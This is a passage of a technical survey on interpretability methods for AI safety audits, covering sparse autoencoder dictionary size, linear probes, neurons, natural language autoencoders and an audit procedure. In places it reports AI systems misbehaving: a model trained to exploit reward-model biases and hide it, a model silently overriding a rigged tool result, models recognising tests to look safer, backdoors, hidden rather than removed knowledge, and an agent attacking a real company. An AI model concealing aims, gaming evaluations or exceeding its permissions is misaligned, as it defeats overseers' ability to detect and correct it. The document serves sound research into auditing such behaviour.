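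Kantamneni and colleagues compared latents with simpler tools by simulating a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They measured how adding latents to the options changed the practitioner's test scores. With plenty of balanced data, a latent classifier had the best validation score on 14 tasks, but adding latents slightly lowered average test performance. Latents brought no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. When some training labels were wrong, a classifier on 128 latents did worse on average than a linear probe.

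A latent can fit its label well in English and still miss the same concept in another language. One latent in a dictionary of 131,000 latents was labeled "mentions of living rooms or parlors" and detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French prompts because it did not fire on the French phrase. An auditor who uses a latent to detect mentions of nerve agents would need to test it in every language that users might write in.

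Pooling over a whole prompt can help latents. An Anthropic study of a synthetic bioweapons dataset found a slight advantage for latents when it used each latent's highest activity anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, and latents beat a last-token probe in 19.6% of them, up from 2.2% without pooling. That share fell to 8.7% when latents also had to beat a probe that could use the whole prompt, so most of the apparent advantage came from comparing a pooled method with one that read a single token.

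*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) suggests that a dictionary's quality matters more than its size. It replaces the usual encoder with a separate search for the best few latents for each activation. With a dictionary learned for this purpose, the method beat ordinary TopK dictionaries on all eight detection datasets tested on Gemma 2 2B. In controlled experiments, using the better search with an ordinary dictionary did not close the gap, because many of that dictionary's directions were wrong. In the same experiments, linear probes were perfect on familiar data but failed on new combinations of concepts, so the harmful-intent probe's robustness may not hold for every task.

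Artificial data gives similar results. In *SynthSAEBench*, where every concept is a direction in the activations, linear probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts, while the best dictionary's latents reached about 0.88. The probes were trained with labels, and the dictionaries had only a quarter as many latents as there were concepts, but the gap shows that latents can do worse than probes even when concepts have the form that dictionaries assume.

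*Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the same 113 tasks with dictionaries 4, 8 and 16 times as large as the activation, but the number of active latents (L0) also rises, from about 32 to 64 to 128, so either change could explain any trend. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) varies dictionary size and sparsity separately. Its new design did best on these tasks with 320 active latents, in dictionaries of both 16,000 and 32,000 latents. With 40 active latents, a nested dictionary matched the new design at layer 12 and beat it at layer 20.

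### Isolating a concept in SAEBench

*SAEBench* is the most systematic comparison of dictionary sizes. Its dictionaries come in seven designs and three sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents), with the same range of target L0 values at each size. The main results come from one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

In every design, larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and had higher label scores. But in most designs, larger dictionaries did worse on a test of whether a few latents isolate a concept. The test starts with a classifier that is supposed to identify people's professions from their biographies but has also learned to rely on their gender. Researchers turn off a few gender-related latents, usually 20, and measure how much the classifier improves at identifying professions. If the gender information is spread over hundreds of latents, removing 20 leaves most of it in place.

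The decline remained when the researchers varied the number of latents they removed between 5 and 500, which suggests that it didn't occur only because 20 latents are a smaller share of a large dictionary. They suspect that feature splitting and absorption caused it. Nested dictionaries are designed to keep broad latents available alongside narrow ones, and they generally improved with size on this test, which supports that explanation.

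Detection scores were less informative about dictionary size. When a classifier could use only one or a few latents, scores were noisy and fell in a narrow range across all sizes and designs, so a higher score is weak evidence that one size is better than another.

No L0 was best for everything. A lower L0 often gave more interpretable latents, but values above 400 did better on two tests of whether concepts could be changed separately. *SAEBench* recommends 50 to 150 as a compromise. Dictionaries of all sizes were trained on the same 500 million tokens, so the largest may have been undertrained relative to the others.

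The benchmark's closest test to a safety task is unlearning of hazardous biology, but only one of the available question sets was usable because Gemma 2 2B had too little knowledge for the others. The advantage of nested dictionaries on the profession test did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and gender poorly. As in the unlearning study, results from a very small model may be a poor guide to choosing a dictionary for a larger one.

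### Discovering what nobody has labelled

Probes do well in these comparisons because someone has already named the concept and collected examples of it. An auditor looking for an unknown problem has no labels to train a probe on. For this reason, Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Smith and colleagues also see most promise in using them to explore unexplained failures.

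Kantamneni and colleagues examined a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent in the million-latent dictionary fired on ungrammatical sentences, including some mislabelled as grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." Three language models voted on 1,000 sentences and disagreed with a quarter of the original labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was considerably more accurate than a linear probe trained on the faulty data.

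However, a probe could have led to the same discovery. The researchers later looked at sentences where a linear probe confidently disagreed with the labels, and most of these were mislabelled too. In another dataset, they used a latent for punctuation to find that AI-written passages tended to end in a full stop and human ones in a space. They found the same flaw by running a probe over ordinary text and reading the tokens on which it scored highest.

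These examples weaken the case for latents only where labels exist, because the probe had to be trained on the faulty labels. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that a probe gives one coarse direction, whereas latents can separate several independent patterns in the same data. Both examples also concern flaws in datasets, and finding a hidden aim in a model is harder. In *AuditBench*, a list of active latents did little to help an agent find planted behaviours.

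### Safe-SAIL

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) looked for finer detail inside known areas of risk. They trained their dictionaries on requests and replies about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism, and labelled 1,758 safety-related latents covering these areas in five layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

The study used a single dictionary size of 20,480 latents, ten times the length of the activation, and cited *SAEBench* for the choice. It compared different numbers of latents active at once and different places in layer 17 from which to take the activations, so its results don't show which dictionary size works best.

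Labelling every candidate dictionary would have been too expensive, so they needed a cheap way to predict which one would yield the most safety latents. They collected 10,000 pairs of requests, in which a language model had rewritten the second request to leave out the risky concept and change as little else as possible. For each latent $k$ and $n$ pairs on a given subject, they calculated

$$freq_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{k,i}\,(1 - D_{k,i})$$

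where $C_{k,i}$ is 1 if the latent fires on the original request in pair $i$ and $D_{k,i}$ is 1 if it fires on the rewritten one. A latent that fires on 400 of 1,000 originals, and also on the rewritten versions of 100 of those, scores 0.3. The researchers counted the latents that scored above 0.25 and later checked this count against the number of safety latents they could label:

| Source of activations | Active latents | Reconstruction error | Latents scoring above 0.25 | Labelled safety latents |
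|---|---|---|---|---|
| One component's output | 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| One component's output | 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| One component's output | 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| One component's output | 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| One component's output | 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |
| Running total between layers | 200 | 0.0858 | 120 | 505 |

The dictionary with the best reconstruction had no safety latents. It used 2,000 latents for activations of 2,048 numbers, so it could reconstruct them well without learning efficient concepts. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly reports that better reconstruction has not improved detection in difficult conditions. The location of the activations also mattered. With 200 active latents, a dictionary trained on one component's output had more than twice as many safety latents as one trained on the running total of component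 outputs.

The count that Weng and colleagues maximised has a drawback for auditors, because it rises when one concept is split into ten latents, even if they cover no new danger. The dictionary with the highest count also had the lowest average label score of those with any safety latents (0.29, compared with 0.38 for the dictionary with 1,000 active latents). A large collection of latents can still have gaps. In a test on 20 pornographic websites, three latents tracked the model's recognition of most of the sites but were barely active for OnlyFans, which the model confidently identified as an adult site.

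Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational, with only preliminary tests of whether changing latents changes behaviour. They also say they have yet to cover deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims. Their collection maps in detail the topics they chose in advance, but this falls short of discovering a danger nobody had thought of.

### Is there a pattern across tasks?

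The studies disagree about dictionary size, and each leaves something else uncontrolled or untested:

| Study and task | Latents | Effect of a larger dictionary | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatua and colleagues, unlearning authors | 4,000–64,000 | More selective in the two largest models, less in the smallest | L0 unknown |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, 113 detection tasks | 16,000–1 million | Almost none | Average may hide differences between tasks |
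| *SAEBench*, isolating gender | 4,000–65,000 | Worse in most designs, better in nested ones | Same training data for every size |
| Weng and colleagues, labelling safety latents | 20,480 | Not tested | Count rewards splitting |

The first and third rows may conflict because their targets differ in breadth. A larger dictionary is more likely to have latents that fire on a narrow target, such as one fictional author, and little else, but it can split a broad concept like gender across many latents. If this is right, the best size for removing knowledge of one nerve agent could be too large for isolating dangerous chemistry in general. The two studies also differ in their models, dictionaries and measures, so testing this explanation would require comparing narrow and broad targets in the same model, with L0 held constant.

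Sparsity has a somewhat more consistent effect than dictionary size. Detection on the 113 tasks improved with a higher L0 (the number of active latents), and the best L0 was 320 in *Shaped SAEs* and 200 in *Safe-SAIL*. Both exceed the L0 of many public dictionaries, but the best value depends on the task. For concepts with labelled examples, the choice between latents and a linear probe usually matters more than dictionary size.

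The largest model in these experiments has 9 billion parameters, which is smaller than the models that safety audits mainly target. Both studies that compared models of different sizes found that the effects differed between them.

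## Can an auditor avoid committing to one dictionary size?

Different safety tasks favour different dictionary sizes, so an auditor may look for a method that doesn't require choosing one. The auditor could use a nested dictionary, which contains several sizes at once, or study the model's own neurons, whose number is fixed. Another option is to describe the model in ordinary language, which requires no dictionary. Each of these methods removes one decision about granularity but usually introduces another.

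### Nested dictionaries

In a nested dictionary, also called a Matryoshka dictionary after the Russian dolls, the latents have a fixed order. In the main example in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves. So do the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. The training loss adds up the errors of these five reconstructions:

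$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

Here $M$ is the set of five sizes, $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and the last term is the same auxiliary term that some ordinary dictionaries use. The first 2,048 latents affect all five errors, while those after the first 30,720 affect only one. Training therefore favours early latents that help with a wide range of text and later ones that capture details.

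The same arrangement discourages feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. For example, a parent and a child concept might each have strength 1 and directions at right angles, with a latent only for the parent in the smallest dictionary. When both concepts are present, that dictionary's squared error is 1 if the parent latent fires, since only the child's part is missing, and 2 if it doesn't. A later latent for the child can write both directions and so correct the full reconstruction, but not the smallest one. Absorption therefore lowers the training loss only if the gain in sparsity outweighs this extra error.

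The researchers tested this on artificial data with 20 concepts arranged in a tree. In an ordinary dictionary, parent latents stopped activating when their children activated, but in a nested one they stayed active. This fits the results on Gemma 2 2B, where nested dictionaries had a much lower absorption rate, though they reconstructed activations somewhat less accurately and took longer to train.

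As dictionary size grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, nested dictionaries improved or held steady on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse. An auditor who uses nesting therefore has less reason to fear that a larger dictionary will lose the broad concepts. On a model trained to play chess, however, nested dictionaries did about as well as other designs when few latents were active and slightly worse when many were.

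Whoever trains a nested dictionary must still choose the number, size and weight of its levels. With three levels instead of five, the reconstruction preserved the model's predictions better, but absorption was worse. With ten, absorption improved slightly, but the reconstruction preserved predictions less well and label scores fell. Giving more weight to the levels that added the most latents made the dictionary behave more like an ordinary one. The researchers concluded that the exact number of levels is not critical, so this choice probably matters less than the choice of size for an ordinary dictionary.

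An auditor who uses a nested dictionary still has to choose its total size and L0. If a concept is too rare to get one of 65,536 latents, putting the latents in order will not give it one. The order also reflects how much each latent helps with reconstruction, which depends on how common its concept is. A latent for nerve agents would probably come late in the order, even if "nerve agents" were the broadest category the audit needed.

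An auditor could get a coarse description by reading only the early latents of a nested dictionary, but a separate small dictionary gives a more accurate one. Researchers compared each level of a nested dictionary of 36,864 latents with an ordinary dictionary of that level's size and similar sparsity, and the ordinary one explained more of the variance each time. Nesting also doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

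A strict hierarchy might not fit the features. The researchers who developed nested dictionaries also trained ordinary ones, with 30 to 10,000 latents, for a small model trained on children's stories. They linked each latent to narrower latents in the next size up. Some narrow latents had several parents, so the researchers kept only the closest parent when they drew a tree. If a similar tree placed a sarin latent under "weapons", an auditor who searched only the "chemistry" branch would miss it.

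### The model's own neurons

A model's developer fixes the number of neurons when designing the network. Auditors don't need a separate training run to get neurons, so there is no extra random seed, and two auditors with the same model will always examine the same units. Each neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the running total that passes from layer to layer. Like a latent, it has a rule for when it fires and a direction it writes.

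Most researchers gave up on neurons because of evidence for superposition, such as a neuron in one small model that responded to both academic citations and Korean text. A rater scored neurons in that model for interpretability on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0. A 2023 OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list two further objections. How a model represents a concept seems to change between layers, and knowledge of a single fact seems to be spread over many neurons.

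Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now thinks the field misread this evidence. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that networks mostly group related things together, and that neurons looked like arbitrary mixtures because of faulty architectures and weak tools. The main evidence from image models comes from InceptionV1. Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but after changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

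Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. (Each neuron has two poles because it can fire positively or negatively.) Many neurons that seem to do several things have come to detect things associated with what they already detected. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

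These percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, so a strict observer could count several jobs where a lenient observer would count a single job. Cammarata acknowledges this, describes the audits as preliminary and presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

The experiments on image models also show that neurons do not have a natural level of detail. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a smaller network one neuron covered many kinds of car, while in a larger one separate neurons covered specific cars. Much the same happens when a dictionary grows, except that here the developer chooses the network's size. An auditor who compares a small model with a large one will get descriptions of different granularity and has no setting to adjust to correct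 this.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the legibility claim more directly on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. An auditor could therefore ignore most of the weak activity in ordinary text, but a small average increase in loss does not show that this activity is safe to ignore when looking for a rare danger.

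Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. From the description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which makes the test as easy for neurons as for latents. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with activity simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. They accept that some neurons have unrelated meanings.

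Shone and Dunlap approach the problem by looking at a neuron's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It contributes the name "John" in both cases, though it looks like an arbitrary mixture when judged by its inputs alone. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

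This is a good answer to the objection that neurons are unreadable, but a readable unit can still be at the wrong level for an audit. An auditor who sees the "John" neuron fire cannot tell whether the model is dealing with password cracking or the Bible. Shone and Dunlap found that facts depend on many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to the fact. To detect one dangerous fact, an auditor would therefore have to decide which neurons to combine, much as they would pool latents from a large dictionary.

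*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses neurons instead of dictionary latents for safety tasks on open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on what made them fire and what they added to the output. At detecting harmful text, the chosen neurons mostly beat searches by keyword or similarity but tended to do worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness they share with latents. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. The advantage of using neurons is that they require neither labels nor a dictionary.

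A neuron also keeps its identity when a developer fine-tunes the model, so an auditor can compare each neuron with the same neuron in the original model without matching the latents of two dictionaries. Shone and Dunlap used such comparisons on models with planted backdoors, emergent misalignment and traits picked up through subliminal learning (training on data that seem unrelated to the trait). They found the neurons behind the trained behaviour and built auditing methods that help find such behaviour from the weights. The comparison requires the original model, though, and would not reveal a problem that both versions share.

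Researchers also examined models from which others had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. When an auditor claims that a model lacks certain knowledge, this matters more than the choice between neurons and latents, because a model that fails every question about a hazardous topic may still contain the facts.

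### Turning an activation into text

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of latents with a few short paragraphs. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If $h$ is the activation, $V$ the verbaliser and $R$ the reconstructor, training lowers the average of

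$$\|h - R(V(h))\|^2$$

The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation $h$, and training makes it more likely to write the ones from which the reconstructor gets closest to $h$. The reconstructor also learns to reconstruct $h$ more accurately from the descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing from drifting too far from how it wrote at the start of training.

Copies of the model produce nonsense at first, so the researchers began by training both parts on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these from snippets of text, summarising the information a language model would need to predict the next words. Reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this stage and 60–80% after the main training.

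The loss doesn't require a description to be true or readable. The two parts could in principle develop a private code, so the researchers tested for one by reordering the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

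Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne." They found the same pattern in four other languages. They suspected the cause was training examples with translated questions but untranslated answers, and later found such examples in the data.

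In another test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis with SAE latents supported the idea that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, because latents for "ends with 91" were active on the original question. The latents gave this narrow detail, and the descriptions gave an account that connected it to the reply.

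The broadest use was to check whether the model suspected that it was being tested. The researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any description referred to an evaluation. They counted more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on a standard programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai.

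Nobody can check these figures against the model's actual beliefs, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the figures changed as expected. The share rose when they steered the model towards the idea that it was in a test and fell when they steered it away. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried. They therefore treat the measure as useful for comparing conditions, but warn against reading a share of 20% as a 20% belief that it is in a test.

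### How NLAs performed on a planted behaviour

For a stricter test, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to have a hidden aim. It was trained on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The resulting habits included adding chocolate to recipes and not advising users to see a doctor. An AI agent had to discover what connected these habits.

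Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12–15% of runs, while agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. This result comes from a single artificial model. NLAs helped agents connect the habits they had found to the hidden aim, but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

The agents with SAEs had a granularity problem because their dictionary had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a biased reward model. Both the dictionary and the NLA were trained on general text that did not include the invented documents. In earlier work on the same task, agents had succeeded with a dictionary trained on the same data as the model. The NLA started with what the model under investigation had learned about the documents, because it was initialised as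 a copy of that model. An auditor would normally be able to make such a copy, but using one makes it harder to tell whether a description comes from the activation or from the verbaliser's own knowledge.

The choice of layer also changed how general the descriptions were. An NLA trained just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned reward models. Descriptions from one trained two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but never the general idea. An auditor who used only the later layer would have had a detailed list of biases with no indication of their common cause.

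### What sets the granularity of a description?

An NLA has no dictionary size, but its descriptions have a length and a format. The verbaliser is instructed to write four or five snippets, and the whole description must be under 500 tokens. The summaries used at the start of training were similar, with four or five features of about 5 to 15 words each, ordered by importance for predicting the next text. Their style persisted through the rest of training. When the researchers shortened finished descriptions to two or three sentences, reconstruction became substantially worse, so length limits how much detail a description can preserve.

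An auditor can't conclude that a topic is absent from the model's representations because such a description omits it. A model might represent nerve agents weakly in a conversation about farming, and the topic might not make the list of four or five. A larger limit would leave room for it but give the auditor more to read.

A latent has the same label whenever it fires, but an NLA may write "sarin" at one token, "chemical weapons" at the next and "dangerous request" at a third. To count how often a concept appears, the auditor therefore also needs a rule for which phrases qualify. In the study of test awareness, the grader counted a reference to a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a science benchmark) but not one to the format of an Indian chemistry exam. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. This suggests that the grader applied their rule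 consistently, but a different rule could have changed the measured rates of test awareness.

An auditor who asks a question about an activation still chooses the granularity, through the wording of the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some verbalisers to answer questions such as whether the model knew it was being evaluated. Simple changes of wording shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. Naming a danger in the question can also prompt a false answer about that danger, whereas asking for an open description doesn't suggest one.

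### Plausible but false descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain claims that are plainly false. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA description included the name of a chronicle that the text did not mention. Most false claims were related to the text's subject, which makes them more believable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

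The most specific part of a description is therefore usually the least reliable. A description that mentions sarin may be good evidence that the model is representing something about chemical weapons but poor evidence that it is representing sarin. The general theme may be enough for an auditor investigating intent, but an auditor investigating a capability often needs the detail.

An auditor can give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which are more likely to be true. The auditor can also delete a claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones on average, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. These tests covered only claims about the text, which a reader can verify. The researchers do not know whether the same patterns hold for claims about what the model believes or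 intends. They also warn that the verbaliser may add inferences that the activation does not contain, which is less likely with a linear probe or a latent.

Intervening on the model is a better check. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the description of one token so that even numbers brought a penalty, then had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. Adding the difference between these to the model's own activation made odd answers much more common, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. Since the edit did not ask for odd numbers, it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear when the researchers ran the same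 prompt on the public version of the model.

Cost forces one more choice, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so the auditor has to sample. If a concern shows up on 1% of tokens and the auditor reads 50 at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is

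$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

The researchers ran into this problem on a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone. The model sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, but the descriptions of the 50 sampled tokens mentioned this suspicion less often than the model's own text did. Sampling was only part of the cause, since even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

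### Dictionaries for a whole turn

An auditor can get a broad description with less work by changing the stretch of text that a dictionary covers. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, averaged the activations over all tokens in one turn of a conversation and trained a dictionary on the averages. If a turn has 500 tokens and 50 latents fire on each, an auditor has 25,000 entries to read with an ordinary dictionary, but only 50 with a turn-averaged dictionary that has the same L0.

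In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answered 95. The most active latents in an ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic. The most active latent in the turn-averaged dictionary concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is closer to what an auditor would want to know.

Der and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the two kinds of dictionary on Qwen 2.5 7B. Claude preferred the turn-averaged latents as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. When it used the latents to identify the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones, which often track particular words and phrases. The results are preliminary, but they fit the idea that averaging preserves a turn's theme at the expense of detail.

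Such a dictionary still has a size and an L0, and it commits the auditor to a whole turn as the unit of time. A concept that the model represents on only one token of a 500-token turn contributes just 0.2% of the average. Turn-averaging would therefore be a poor way to look for a brief thought about avoiding detection, though it could help an auditor decide which turns to examine token by token.

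### Anthropic's shift in priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from relying on one complete decomposition. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team's main long-term aim was once to break models into interpretable components and describe how these produce behaviour. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 18 months, and on studying what models do "at different levels of abstraction".

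Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers need ways to monitor activations directly. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Developers also have to investigate real incidents, including attacks on outside computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

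The update suggests that a team with long experience of training dictionaries does not expect one level of description to meet its immediate needs. But the update only sets priorities, and is not evidence that a complete decomposition is impossible. Lindsey notes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which circumstances drove its decision. When Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, the important circumstance was its belief that it had permission. Investigators could choose the right level of description only after they had begun to test explanations of the attack.

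## How should an auditor choose the granularity and report the choice?

An auditor who examines a model before release needs a way to choose the level of description in advance, unlike someone investigating an attack, who can change the level as they learn what happened. Some researchers would choose whatever level works best on a test task. Others would keep looking for units that the model uses, and some doubt that any choice of units could support a claim that a danger is absent.

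### Choosing by results

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for choosing by results. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them mainly by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. It now considers this a mistake, because nobody knew what a somewhat lower error meant for an SAE's usefulness. The team learned more from proxy tasks (tests that stand in for a real goal), such as finding a hidden aim that other researchers have trained into a model. It concluded that SAEs are good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but a researcher with a clear target does better to collect examples of it.

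In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the team's examples, the model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

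An auditor can apply this approach to granularity by trying several levels on a task with known answers, much as Leask and colleagues advise for dictionary size. How reliable the result is depends on the task. The DeepMind team warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a test by catching explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception.

The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this approach selects tools that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. Tools that read a model's internals take more resources than tools that use only its inputs and outputs, yet they have to outperform those simpler tools on the same measure. This is a fair worry for audits, since a level of explanation that works on known behaviours may do so for reasons that don't carry over to unknown ones. But an auditor who ignores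 results has to rely on reconstruction error or label scores, which are worse guides.

### Looking for the model's own units

If a model has definite parts, an auditor could use them as units and would not need to choose a dictionary size. Parameter decomposition looks for these parts in the model's weights instead of its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are the natural place to look for a model's mechanisms if training writes them there. According to *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), a network cannot implement more mechanisms than it has parameters.

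The main evidence comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which compares decompositions of one model at four capacities, the largest eight times the smallest. The number of pieces active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. The paper compares this with transcoders, dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input. They used nearly all their latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

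The difference comes from how the method trains its pieces. For each token, it marks some pieces as important, then turns the others on or off in many combinations and requires the model's output to stay about the same. If the method replaced one general piece with 20 narrow ones and marked a different one as important in each context, turning on the other 19 would make the output too large and push it in the wrong direction. Training therefore discourages the split. Training an ordinary dictionary doesn't discourage it in this way, because the narrow latents can stay inactive.

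The decomposed model has only 67 million parameters, yet removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces changes its output drastically. A search of about 20 steps for the most damaging combination shifted the output probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.83, and a search of 320 steps shifted them by 40.2. Researchers also still have to choose a granularity, because each piece belongs to a single weight matrix and pieces must be clustered into larger components. The number of components depends on a setting that the researchers did not tune carefully. Parameter decomposition justifies more research on the model's own units, but an auditor of a large model cannot rely on it yet.

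### How much is a clean result worth?

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) does not expect current research to produce highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability, but still values interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Claims that deception is absent are a particular problem, because the auditor may have missed it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) adds that a single unstable result can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

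An auditor can accept all this and still put a number on a clean result. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden aim. Let $d$ be the share of hidden aims that the method finds, and $f$ the share of harmless models on which it raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the probability of a hidden aim becomes

$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a problem ($p = 0.10$), and the method detects 80% of problems ($d = 0.80$) and wrongly flags 5% of models without one ($f = 0.05$). A clean result then lowers the probability of a problem from 10% to 2.3%. If the method detects only 30% of problems ($d = 0.30$), a clean result lowers the probability only to 7.6%. How much a clean result lowers the probability therefore depends mostly on $d$, which the auditor has to estimate by testing the method on models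 with known problems.

### A procedure

The following procedure is a synthesis of these positions and the experiments on dictionary size. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. State the claim. Say which behaviour it concerns, on what kind of text, whether it is about capability or intent, and whether it asserts presence or absence.
2. Decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger.
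3. Try several levels of granularity on models with planted behaviours, keeping L0 constant when comparing dictionary sizes.
4. Fix the level, the thresholds and the statistical test before examining the target model.
5. Repeat the analysis at one coarser and one finer level, which the plan should also name in advance.
6. Compare the result with a linear probe trained on the same labelled examples, and run the whole analysis on a model with random weights.

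*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends specifying which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Once these are specified, which explanation is best no longer depends on the investigator's preferences. An investigator could still pick questions that favour a particular answer, but readers could see that choice.

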